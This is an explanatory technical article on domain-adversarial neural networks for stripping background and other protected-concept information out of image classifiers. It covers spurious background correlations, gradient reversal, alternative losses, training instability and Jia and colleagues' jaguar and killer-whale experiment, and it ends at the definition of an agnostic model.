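# Domain-adversarial neural networks for removing background and other context from image classifiers

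## Why classifiers rely on backgrounds, and what a right reason is

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) learns to predict one property of its input while discarding the information needed to predict another. Researchers first built it for domain adaptation, which means training a model on one kind of data so that it works on a different kind. Jia, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Right for the Right Reason*, proposed it for image classifiers that should recognise an animal or object without relying on the scene around it. The context is that scene and anything else in the image other than the thing to be classified. A protected concept is a property that the classifier should not use, such as the type of background.

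An image classifier turns the pixels of a photograph into a label such as "killer whale". Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Most of the chain converts the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, and a short final stage uses that list to compute a probability for each label. Training needs labelled photographs and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. For every weight, the software computes a gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. Papers call this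 ordinary training ERM (empirical risk minimisation).

The loss doesn't specify which features a classifier should use. If every whale in the training images is in the sea and every jaguar is on land, weights that respond to water lower the loss just as well as weights that respond to fins. Real photographs come close to this. Jia and colleagues report that the killer whales in their images from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, always appear in or next to the ocean. Water may also be easier to learn than fins. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) point out that neural networks are biased towards simple features, even irrelevant ones. Backgrounds tend to have such features and often dominate the image. In their example, a classifier separates cows from camels by grass and sand.

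A spurious correlation is a link between context and label that holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. Ordinary testing does little to expose one, because developers usually test on images held back from the same collection, where the whales are also at sea.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known example, from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) built a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training images so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other images, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

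The experiment itself was about people. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, ten of the classifier's predictions, including one wolf without snow and one husky on snow, both misclassified. Ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same images with explanations marking the regions that had counted most towards each prediction. Now three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. (There was no comparison group that simply looked twice.)

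The study gives some evidence that explanations help people notice a bad cue, but almost none about how often ordinary classifiers pick one up, because Ribeiro and colleagues made this classifier bad on purpose. It was a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, on features from an early layer of an existing network. Snow perfectly separated the two classes in its 20 training images, so it was unlikely to learn anything else. *CLAD* (Wang, Machiraju and colleagues, 2022) nonetheless calls the reliance on snow a well-known example of background bias in neural networks. It includes a heat map, a picture of the image regions that most affect a network's output, in which two networks trained more normally appear to respond to the snow around a wolf, but only for one photograph.

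### How much classifiers rely on backgrounds

The usual starting point for measuring this reliance at scale is the Backgrounds Challenge, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Noise or Signal*. They built a dataset called ImageNet-9 by grouping part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. Then they cut the objects out of the test images and pasted them onto new backgrounds. One version takes the background from another image of the same class, and another takes it from an image of a random class. The difference in accuracy between these two versions is called the BG-gap. Both versions contain artifacts from cutting and pasting, so the gap mostly isolates the effect of what the background depicts.

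The networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes had gaps of roughly 13 to 22 percentage points. Networks trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 points, a difference they could not explain. Networks trained only on backgrounds still labelled 40 to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For about 35% of the test images, a network classified the original photograph correctly but made a mistake when the object was placed on a random background. Editing the images must have caused some of these mistakes, since accuracy also falls when the new background comes from the right class.

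These networks are now old. Wang and colleagues later set several versions of one of them, a standard design called ResNet-50, side by side (accuracy in per cent, gap in points):

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Original images | Same-class background | Random-class background | BG-gap | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| ImageNet-9 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 73.4 | 14.1 | 42.9 |
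| ImageNet-9 with random backgrounds | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 0.4 | 12.8 |
| CLAD | 95.9 | 90.1 | 87.5 | 2.6 | 31.3 |

CLAD, Wang and colleagues' own method, adds a loss term that pulls together the features of the same object on different backgrounds and pushes apart those of different objects on similar backgrounds.

Newer classifiers still rely on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested them on a graded scale of mismatch between object and background, where earlier work had compared only matching and random backgrounds. They removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted in objects from 918 classes, which gave 953,862 composite images on 260 backgrounds. They measured the mismatch in each composite as the distance between the pasted object's class and the original object's class, counting two classes as close if the final layers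 of ten trained classifiers use similar weights to recognise them. All 35 models tested, from old ResNets to larger recent designs, became less accurate as the mismatch grew, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant pairs. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after adjusting for the size and position of the object and for the difficulty of individual backgrounds and cutouts. When the original object was removed and nothing was pasted in, six representative models still named its exact class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes.

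This decline is an average, and on 76 of the 260 backgrounds accuracy tended to rise with distance, more often in human-made settings than in nature. The decline also depends on using a distance scale built from classifiers. When distances are taken from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, the curve is U-shaped. Bersch and colleagues checked for circularity and found that accuracy also declined for models that had not been used to build the scale.

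Vision-language models, which take an image together with text and can answer questions about it, also rely on context, despite having learned from far more varied data. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, asked several of them whether a given object was in a photograph. For each kind of object, they had GPT-4 propose cues that often accompany it, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and used an object detector to sort real photographs by whether each cue was present. When the object was present in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini fell from 88.0% with the cue to 67.6% without it. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from 2026, fell from 96.9% to 86.4%. When the object was absent, Qwen3.5-9B still reported it in 6.8% of images with the cue, compared with 0.3% of images without it.

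These figures are for the most influential cue that Hosseini and colleagues found for each object, so they overstate the effect of a typical cue. Photographs without the usual cue may also be harder for other reasons, for instance because the object is small or half hidden. Still, telling the models which cues were unreliable did not close the gap. A simple classifier trained on one model's image features showed a similar gap, which suggests that the problem arises before the model processes language.

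Other tests also suggest that models rely on backgrounds. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) describes a test of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on frames that show a person performing one action against the background of another. CLIP named the person's action in 4.32% of cases and the action suggested by the background in 15.07%. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to count things such as the stripes on an altered Adidas logo. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

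Average accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on context, so many papers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among groups of test images that share a label and a context. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Roder and Schweighofer found that ordinary training gave 93.6% accuracy on average and 74.9% in the worst group. When they left out the 240 mismatched training images, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

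Among large existing models with no training on the task, CLIP got 31.5% in the worst group, and Qwen3-VL, whose prompt told it to ignore the background, got 70.6%. On a different dataset, dog breeds in artificial scenes, CLIP got at least 79.6% in its worst group. How much a model relies on context varies a good deal with the task, so a single figure for "background bias" may not apply to other tasks.

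### When context is a good reason

Using context is not in itself a mistake. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier that reports an elephant in a telephone box is probably wrong, and one that takes the telephone box into account will do better. People use context too. In Bersch and colleagues' tests, the models scored 12 to 16 points lower on objects against a plain black, white or noisy background than on the original photographs. In the table above, the network trained on random backgrounds has almost no BG-gap, but it does 7.6 points worse than its counterpart on ordinary photographs.

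A little probability explains why. Write *y* for the label, *o* for the appearance of the object and *c* for the context. If the animal's appearance does not depend on the background once its species is known, then

$$P(y \mid o, c) \propto P(o \mid y)\, P(y \mid c).$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence from the animal, and the second is how common each label is in that context. Suppose a blurred animal on snow looks three times as likely to be a husky as a wolf, but nine out of ten animals photographed on snow in the training data are wolves. The odds of husky to wolf are then 3 × 1/9, or one to three, so "wolf" is the right bet for the training data. In a sled-dog kennel where nine out of ten animals on snow are huskies, the correct odds are 27 to one for "husky". The classifier still answers "wolf" there because it uses the proportions it learned from the training data.

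The value of context also differs between classes. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, removed the background from 50 images of every ImageNet class. Accuracy fell for many classes, but for others it fell only slightly or rose. They conclude that suppressing all background information removes useful evidence as well as misleading evidence.

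Whether a cue is a wrong reason depends on the task and on where the model will be used. Relying on the sea does no harm in a survey that photographs whales from ships, because the sea is in every picture, but it could cause a service that looks for stranded whales on beaches to miss them. There can also be reasons to rule out a cue that have nothing to do with accuracy. Jia and colleagues argue that a decision about a job should not rest on gender or race, and that a system should not infer a person's gender from the background of a photograph, even where the correlation is real and stable. A classifier that follows such a rule may be less accurate, which they consider acceptable.

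### Containing, using and being harmed

"The classifier relies on the background" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement over methods like DANN comes from running them together.

Saying that a classifier relies on context, such as the background, can mean three things. The first is that its features *contain* information about the context, so the kind of background can be predicted from the features alone. To test this, researchers train a probe, a new classifier that predicts the background from the features, while keeping the original network fixed. The second is that its prediction *depends* on the context, so changing the background and leaving the object alone changes the output. The third is that its accuracy *drops* when the context changes, which worst-group accuracy and the BG-gap are designed to measure.

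A network's features can contain a concept that doesn't affect the prediction, because the final stage may give the relevant numbers no weight. A probe that finds the background in the features therefore shows only that the background is available. Bersch and colleagues found something similar for objects in ViT-B/16, a network that divides an image into 196 small patches. They examined cases where many patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was wrong. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was among the network's top five.

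A prediction can likewise depend on the background without much loss of accuracy. Among the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes, the weakest labelled 41.5% of bare backgrounds correctly and had a BG-gap of 22.0 points. The strongest labelled 45.7% correctly, yet its gap was only 13.0 points, presumably because it was also better at recognising the objects. CLAD labels 31.3% of bare backgrounds correctly, far more than the ResNet-50 trained on the whole of ImageNet, yet its gap is less than half as large. A small gap is useful to anyone who wants reliable labels, but it does not establish that the background plays no part in them.

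Conversely, accuracy may fall after an edit for reasons other than the concept. Rough outlines and odd lighting can also cause errors, which is why Xiao and colleagues use same-class backgrounds and Bersch and colleagues make statistical adjustments.

If the features contain no trace of the concept, a prediction computed from them cannot depend on it. Jia and colleagues therefore call a model agnostic when no algorithm can predict the protected concept from its features better than chance. This standard is much stricter than good accuracy on unusual backgrounds, and it is why their method acts on the features rather than directly on the final predictions.

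## How the three-part network removes a concept

Jia and colleagues adopted a design developed for a different problem, domain adaptation. Labelled images are expensive, and developers often have plenty of one kind, such as computer-generated road signs, when they need a classifier for another, such as photographs of real signs. The labelled images are called the source domain, and the unlabelled images that the classifier is meant for are called the target domain. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained a classifier on the source labels while changing its features so that a second classifier could not distinguish source images from target images.

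### The error bound behind the design

Ganin and colleagues took the idea from a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. The theorem uses a measure of how different two domains are, the H-divergence. Let *H* be a set of yes-or-no classifiers, for instance all those that a network of a given shape can express. The H-divergence between source *S* and target *T* is

$$d_H(S,T) = 2\,\sup_{h \in H}\,\bigl|\,P_{x \sim S}[h(x)=1] - P_{x \sim T}[h(x)=1]\,\bigr|.$$

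The divergence is twice the difference between the two domains in the rate of "yes" answers, measured for the classifier in *H* that makes this difference largest. If that classifier answers "yes" for 90% of source images and 30% of target images, the divergence is 1.2. It is 0 when no classifier in *H* can separate the domains at all, and 2 when one separates them perfectly.

Nobody can search all of *H*, so researchers train one classifier to tell the domains apart and measure its error rate ε on new images. The estimate is 2(1 − 2ε). If "yes" means "source", the classifier in the example is wrong on 10% of source images and 30% of target images. Its average error rate is 20%, which again gives 1.2.

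Leaving out terms that shrink as the number of images grows, the theorem states that every classifier *h* in *H* satisfies

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + d_H(S,T) + \beta,$$

where *R* is the error rate in a domain and β is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in *H* can reach on both domains. Ordinary training already lowers the source error. Ganin and colleagues' addition was to lower the divergence too, by computing it on the features and adjusting the extractor until the domains overlap.

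Their training does not control β, which can be large even when the domains are impossible to tell apart. This would happen if the features of source cats coincided with those of target dogs, and the features of source dogs with those of target cats, making every target label wrong. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, say it is typical to assume that β is small enough to ignore. The guarantee also requires a second classifier at least as flexible as the label predictor, since a weak one could miss differences between the domains that the label predictor uses.

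The method worked well on the image tests of its day. The table gives accuracy in the target domain, in per cent:

| Source and target | Source labels only | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, then the same digits over patches of photographs | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Synthetic numbers, then house numbers | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| House numbers, then handwritten digits | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
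| Synthetic road signs, then real ones | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |

The first row comes closest to removing a background, because Ganin and colleagues made the target images by blending plain digits with patches of colour photographs. DANN closed a little over half of the gap between no adaptation and training on the target images. But it used unlabelled examples of the new backgrounds, which someone trying to rule out a background cue may not have.

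On product reviews the gains were much smaller. DANN beat a matching ordinary network on nine of twelve transfers between product categories, by at most 2.2 percentage points, and did worse on two. The same experiments also showed that good transfer did not require low divergence, which fits the theorem poorly. Features from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a corrupted copy, helped classifiers adapt to new product categories even though the features made the categories easier to tell apart than the raw data did.

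### A concept in place of the domain

Jia and colleagues kept all three parts of the network and changed what the second branch predicts. Instead of predicting the domain an image came from, it predicts the protected concept, such as whether a scene is a coast or a forest path. Write θ_f for the weights of the feature extractor, θ_y for those of the label predictor and θ_p for those of the concept branch. Let *L_y* and *L_p* be the average losses on the label and the concept. The objective is then

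$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_p) = (1-\alpha)\,L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \alpha\,L_p(\theta_f,\theta_p),$$

where the trade-off weight α lies between 0 and 1. Training looks for a saddle point, a set of weights that satisfies two conditions at once:

$$(\hat\theta_f,\hat\theta_y) = \arg\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y} E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\hat\theta_p), \qquad \hat\theta_p = \arg\max_{\theta_p} E(\hat\theta_f,\hat\theta_y,\theta_p).$$

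The concept loss enters *E* with a minus sign, so the concept branch maximises *E* by minimising its own loss. At a saddle point, the branch predicts the concept as well as it can from the current features, and no change to the extractor and label predictor would lower *E* further with the branch held fixed.

Most other papers, including Ganin and colleagues', write the objective as *L_y* − λ*L_p*. Dividing Jia and colleagues' version by (1 − α) gives this form, with λ = α/(1 − α). An α of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of 1, and an α of 0.8 to a λ of 4. An α of 1 corresponds to no finite λ.

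After the substitution, a trained classifier still measures how much the features reveal, but the error bound no longer applies. The bound concerns classifying the same things in two domains, and Jia and colleagues' scene photographs have no animal labels, so there is no animal classification error on them to bound.

The substitution also makes the task harder. Synthetic and real images of road signs usually show the same types of sign, so the type reveals little about the domain. But if every killer whale in the training images is at sea, any feature that identifies the whale also predicts the sea. A branch trained on those images could then predict the sea better than chance even if the features contained no information about water.

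### One training step

Suppose a batch contains animal photographs with animal labels and scene photographs with scene labels. In the forward pass, the extractor turns every image into features. The label predictor uses the features of the animal photographs to compute a probability for each animal label, and the concept branch uses those of the scene photographs to compute a probability for each scene label. The software then calculates both −log *p* losses.

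Next comes the backward pass. Backpropagation starts at each loss and works back through the layers one at a time, using the chain rule of calculus to find the gradient for every weight. With step size μ, the updates are

$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu(1-\alpha)\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_p \leftarrow \theta_p - \mu\alpha\frac{\partial L_p}{\partial \theta_p},$$

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left[(1-\alpha)\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \alpha\frac{\partial L_p}{\partial \theta_f}\right].$$

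The label predictor and the concept branch each take a step that lowers their own loss. The extractor's step lowers the label loss and raises the concept loss. If the sign inside the bracket were a plus, this would be standard training on two tasks, and the features would carry more information about the scene.

Standard software adds up gradients and then steps downhill, so it needs an extra component to produce that minus sign. Ganin and colleagues use a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the extractor and the concept branch and has no weights of its own. It passes the features on unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass. No mathematical function can do both, because a function that returns its input has a derivative of 1. Ganin and colleagues therefore call the layer a "pseudo-function" defined by two incompatible equations, though it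 takes only a few lines of code to implement. The backward pass reaches the branch's own weights before the reversal layer, so the branch still learns normally and only the extractor receives the flipped gradient.

After training, developers can discard the concept branch. The finished classifier consists of the extractor and the label predictor, and it runs no slower than an ordinary one.

### An example with two cues

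A network with two weights is small enough to follow by hand. Let each image have an object cue *o* and a background cue *b*, both either 0 or 1. The extractor computes a single feature,

$$z = w_o\,o + w_b\,b,$$

with both weights starting at 0.5. The label predictor and the concept branch are logistic with weight 1, which means that each turns *z* into the probability σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Let α be 0.5 and the step size 0.1, and hold the two heads fixed so that only the extractor changes.

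An animal photograph has both cues, (*o*, *b*) = (1, 1), and its label is 1. The feature is *z* = 1, so the label predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.731. For a loss of −log σ(*z*), the gradient with respect to *z* is σ(*z*) − 1, here −0.269. Both weights have this gradient because both cues equal 1. Each weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.269, or about 0.0134, so the update doesn't favour the animal over its background.

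A scene photograph has no animal, so (*o*, *b*) = (0, 1), and its concept label is 1. Here *z* = 0.5, and the concept branch assigns the correct scene a probability of 0.622. The gradient with respect to *z* is −0.378. Because *o* is 0, the gradient for the object weight is also 0. An ordinary step would raise the background weight, but the reversal layer lowers it instead, by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.378, or about 0.0189.

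If both images are in one batch, the new weights are:

| | Start | Animal photograph | Scene photograph | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object weight *w_o* | 0.500 | +0.0134 | 0 | 0.513 |
| Background weight *w_b* | 0.500 | +0.0134 | −0.0189 | 0.495 |

The network has begun to separate the animal from the background because one cue appears without the other in the scene photograph. If we remove the scene photograph and put the concept label on the animal photograph instead, the concept gradient is also −0.269 for both weights. After reversal it cancels the label gradient exactly, so both weights stay at 0.5. The reversal layer's only information about which part of *z* is "background" comes from the images and their labels.

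### Why the trade-off weight starts small

The objective reduces to ordinary training at α = 0. At α = 1, the factor (1 − α) removes the label loss, so if training starts there, the extractor learns nothing about the label. In the example, the scene photograph would lower *w_b* and no image would raise *w_o*. More generally, an extractor that outputs the same features for every image satisfies this objective perfectly, because those features contain no information about the scene or anything else.

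Jia and colleagues nevertheless argue that α should ideally be 1, because at any lower value the extractor can still reduce its total loss by keeping forbidden information that helps enough with the label. They propose raising α slowly, so that the extractor has already learned about the animals by the time the label loss fades out. Once α reaches 1, no gradient preserves what the extractor has learned about the label, so the outcome may depend on when training stops. Their experiment compared fixed values of α between 0 and 1 rather than a gradual increase.

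Ganin and colleagues had a different reason for starting low. Early in training the second branch makes almost random predictions, and reversing its gradient mostly adds noise to the extractor. They set

$$\lambda = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1,$$

where *p* is the fraction of training completed. The weight is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. They applied the schedule only to the extractor and trained the domain branch at full strength throughout, so that it learned as fast as the label predictor. In Jia and colleagues' formula, by contrast, a small α slows the concept branch as well. The end points also differ greatly: Ganin and colleagues stop at λ = 1, which is only α = 0.5.

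### Where the concept labels come from

In domain adaptation, developers already have labels for the second branch because they know which collection each image came from. For a protected concept, they have to get the labels from another source.

One option is to label the concept on every training image. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, did this with images they had biased on purpose. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own typical colour, and they sorted photographs of dogs and cats by hand into bright and dark animals. One of their training sets contains only bright dogs and dark cats, so the label and the concept always agree, as in the version of the two-cue example where the gradients cancel. Kim and colleagues still report better accuracy than ordinary training gave, so the two-cue example must leave something out. A real network has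 many features, and some may respond to brightness without responding to the shape of a dog.

Labels on each image are more useful when the training images include exceptions to the correlation. A bright cat gives the concept branch the same kind of evidence as the empty scene in the example. But exceptions are rare when a correlation is strong, and someone has to look at every image to find them.

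Jia and colleagues instead used a separate set of scene photographs, which avoids relabelling the animal photographs and provides images of backgrounds alone. Their formula, which follows Ganin and colleagues', sums the concept loss over both the animal and scene photographs. This makes sense in domain adaptation, where every image belongs to a known domain. But Jia and colleagues describe scene labels only for the scene photographs and do not explain what scene label an animal photograph would have.

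Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, extended the approach to several concepts at once. They wanted face classifiers to predict, for example, age without using gender, ancestral origin or the direction of the head. Because few datasets have labels for all of these, each concept has its own branch and its own dataset. One of the datasets is new and contains 14,000 faces labelled by ancestral origin.

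When the scene photographs and the labelled images come from separate datasets, training may fail to remove the background if the two sets differ too much. Training removes the features that distinguish scenes in the scene photographs. The sea behind a whale may be a blurred grey strip, and training doesn't require the extractor to encode it in the same way as a wide view of a coast. If the extractor uses different features for the two, the branch's accuracy can fall to chance on the scene photographs while the label predictor can still use the whale's background.

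A third source is an existing classifier. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) removed scene information from models that recognise human actions in video. Their videos had no scene labels, so they used the predictions of a network trained on 365 types of scene. Accuracy on a new video dataset was 56.2% with the network's full list of probabilities, 54.5% with only its most likely scene, and 53.6% without scene removal. They attribute the difference between the first two to the many similar scene types, which often make the choice of a single scene arbitrary. Using an existing classifier takes the least work for a large dataset, but the branch also learns the classifier's errors. A scene classifier may also rely on spurious correlations. For example, if it recognises stables by the horses in them, training will partly remove information about horses too.

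### Other losses for the extractor

Plain reversal raises the concept loss, which can grow without limit when the branch is confidently wrong. But a branch that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right. With two equally common scenes, a branch that gives the correct scene a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, far above the 0.69 of random guessing, yet anyone could recover the scene by reversing its answers. *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks* (2018) describes this problem and proposes raising the loss only to the level of random guessing, and lowering it again if the branch does worse than that.

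Alvi and colleagues avoid the problem with a confusion loss, which pushes the branch's probabilities towards equal values. For *K* possible concept labels it is

$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k.$$

With two labels, the confusion loss is 0.69 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 1.20 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, whichever label is correct. The loss is therefore equally high whether the branch is confidently right or confidently wrong. Alvi and colleagues knew of Jia and colleagues' method but chose the confusion loss over reversal for this reason.

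Training with a confusion loss alternates between two steps because the extractor and the branches have different objectives. One step trains the branches to predict the concepts from the current features. The other holds the branches fixed and updates the extractor and label predictor on the label loss plus a weighted confusion loss. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), a study of classifiers for skin lesions, also combines the confusion loss with gradient reversal.

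The features can still contain the concept even when the branch's predictions are close to chance. In the two-cue example, shrinking *w_b* to 0.05 would lower the branch's probability for the scene photograph to 0.51. Yet *b* would still be perfectly readable from *z* on images without an animal if the branch used a larger weight. *TEMPER* (2026), which removes personal attributes from the features of face recognition systems, rescales the features to a standard spread before they reach the branch, so the extractor gains no advantage by shrinking them. It also trains on batches with equal numbers of each attribute, so a branch with no information should predict them all with equal probability. *TEMPER* also mentions that the attribute can survive if the extractor moves it into combinations of features that the current branch no longer uses.

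**Mutual information.** Other researchers start from a quantity that does not depend on any particular branch. The mutual information between the concept *C* and the features *Z* is

$$I(C;Z) = H(C) - H(C \mid Z),$$

where *H*(*C*) is the uncertainty about the concept before seeing the features and *H*(*C* | *Z*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. (This *H* is entropy and has nothing to do with the set of classifiers above.) For two equally common scenes, the mutual information is one bit if the features settle the matter and zero if they are independent of the scene. Zero mutual information would satisfy Jia and colleagues' definition of an agnostic model, because no algorithm can beat chance on a concept that is independent of the features.

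The mutual information between scene and features is hard to compute because it requires the true probability of each scene given the features. Kim and colleagues substitute the concept branch's own probabilities. *H*(*C*) is fixed by the data, so they train the extractor to increase the entropy of those probabilities, which makes the branch less certain. They also use gradient reversal. Their method is therefore closer to a mixture of the confusion loss and DANN than its derivation suggests, and its estimate of the mutual information is only as accurate as the branch's probabilities.

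According to Kim and colleagues, the network first learns to classify by the bias because it is the easy cue. The branch then learns to detect the bias, and the extractor gradually drops it. By the end the branch predicts poorly, which they say is because the features no longer contain the bias, not because the branch is badly trained. This is the intended outcome, but the branch's accuracy alone can't confirm it, since a badly trained branch would also predict poorly.

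Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, use a separate network *T* that gives a score to each pair of features and concept label. It estimates the information from

$$I(C;Z) \ge \max_T \left( \mathbb{E}_{\text{real pairs}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}[e^{T}] \right).$$

A real pair combines an image's features with its own concept label, and a shuffled pair combines them with the concept label of another image. If features and concept are independent, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution and the best possible estimate is zero. Training alternates between improving this estimate and changing the extractor to lower it.

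Ragonesi and colleagues stress that the estimator, unlike a concept branch, does not compete with the extractor, so they can train it fully at every step. The contrast seems overstated, because the extractor is still trained to minimize a quantity that another network is trained to maximize, as in DANN. The practical advantage they claim is that the gradients remain useful when that other network is good. Because the formula gives a lower bound on the information, a weak estimator will underestimate it, much as a weak concept branch does.

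**Taking the label into account.** None of these changes deals with a label that always comes with the same background, such as whales that are always at sea. One answer is to condition the branch on the label by giving it the true label along with the features. The branch can then improve only by finding background information in the features beyond what "whale" already implies, so training no longer penalises the extractor for recognising the animal. But this works only if some of the whales are not at sea. If they all are, the label already determines the background, so the branch has nothing more to learn from the features and the extractor gets no useful pressure to drop information about the water.

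*Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) uses a related idea for statistical studies that rely on predicted outcomes. Its adversary penalises prediction errors that correlate with a chosen variable. The predictions can still vary with that variable as long as the true outcomes vary in the same way, so this is a weaker requirement than removing the variable from the features.

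### Unstable training

Adversarial training has a reputation for being difficult, and the two-cue example shows one cause. If we now use only the scene photograph and let the concept branch's weight *v* change as well, each step lowers *w_b* by an amount proportional to *v* and raises *v* by the same proportion of *w_b*. The background weight falls from 0.5 to zero, where it should stop. But *v* is still positive, so *w_b* keeps falling and becomes negative. The feature then reveals the background with its sign reversed. In response, *v* falls until it is negative too, and the reversed gradient pushes *w_b* back up.

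With infinitely small steps, *w_b*² + *v*² would stay constant, and the two weights would circle the point where both are zero without reaching it. With finite steps, they spiral slowly outwards. Other terms in a real objective, including the label loss, can damp or outweigh this motion.

Acuna and colleagues analyse the general case as a game between three players, the extractor and the two classifiers, each with its own loss. They look for a local Nash equilibrium, a point where no player can lower its loss by a small change of its own weights. Near such a point, ordinary gradient descent with a reversal layer converges only if the step size stays below a limit, and the stronger the circular motion, the lower the limit. (The analysis assumes that training starts close to an equilibrium, which Acuna and colleagues concede may not be true and is hard to check.)

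In their experiments on digits, plain gradient descent was the most stable of the usual optimisers. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, was the least stable and diverged at step sizes above 0.001. They recommend a Runge–Kutta method, a standard technique for following curved paths. Its simplest version takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then takes the real step using the average of the old and new gradients. The method raised DANN's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8% on a benchmark that goes from synthetic to real images. Computing the extra gradient slowed training by less than a factor of two. These results are for domain adaptation, and a steadier path to an equilibrium does not necessarily remove more of a protected concept.

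Balancing the branch and the extractor is a separate problem. If the branch learns too slowly, the extractor trains against an outdated measure of what the features contain. If the branch becomes too accurate, the reversed gradient shrinks, as Ragonesi and colleagues point out. With two scenes, the gradient of the branch's loss with respect to its raw score has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the branch gives the correct scene. When *p* is 0.99, the branch passes back a gradient of only 0.01, just when the features reveal the scene most clearly.

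*A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) replaces reversal with alternating updates in which the extractor learns to make the branch predict the wrong domain. The size of the gradient is then *p*, which is 0.99 in the same situation. This made training steadier in some initial experiments, but the paper recommends trying both versions.

Many practical remedies keep the branch slightly ahead of the extractor. Alvi and colleagues gave their classification layers a learning rate ten times that of the rest of the network. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which uses gradient reversal to remove gender, gives the branch its own optimiser and a learning rate five times the extractor's. *ALBAR* (2025) trains video action-recognition models to respond to motion and not to a still scene. An entropy loss prevented training from collapsing, but accuracy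 still swung widely between checks. *ALBAR* fixed this with a gradient penalty, an extra loss that keeps the features from changing sharply when a motionless clip changes slightly.

*Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) still describes DANN as sensitive to the schedule for λ and to the relative capacity of the branch and extractor, with a risk that the adapted model does worse than an unadapted one.

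Developers normally choose settings such as the trade-off weight by accuracy on held-back images. If those images share the training data's spurious correlation, a weight of zero will tend to score best. Ragonesi and colleagues suggest choosing, among models that fit the training data well, the one with the lowest estimated mutual information between features and concept. In their experiments, such models also did best on images without the correlation. The rule needs no unbiased images, but it relies on the estimator detecting any information about the concept that remains in the features.

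## The first experiment: jaguars, killer whales and their backgrounds

Jia and colleagues tested their method on jaguars and killer whales, which live in very different places. The protected concept was the type of scene, either forest path or coast. Their results show that a small network learned backgrounds along with animals. The evidence that the concept branch corrected this is much weaker, although they concluded that a DANN "successfully removes unwanted contextual information, and makes decisions for the right reasons".

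### The definition of an agnostic model

For an agnostic model, Jia and colleagues require that no algorithm can beat chance at predicting the protected concept from the features. If *G_f*(*x*) stands for the features of an image *x*, *C* for the concept and *g* for any such algorithm, the condition is

$$\max_g P\bigl[g(G_f(x)) = C\bigr] = \max_c P(C = c).$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, which is 50% for two equally common scenes.

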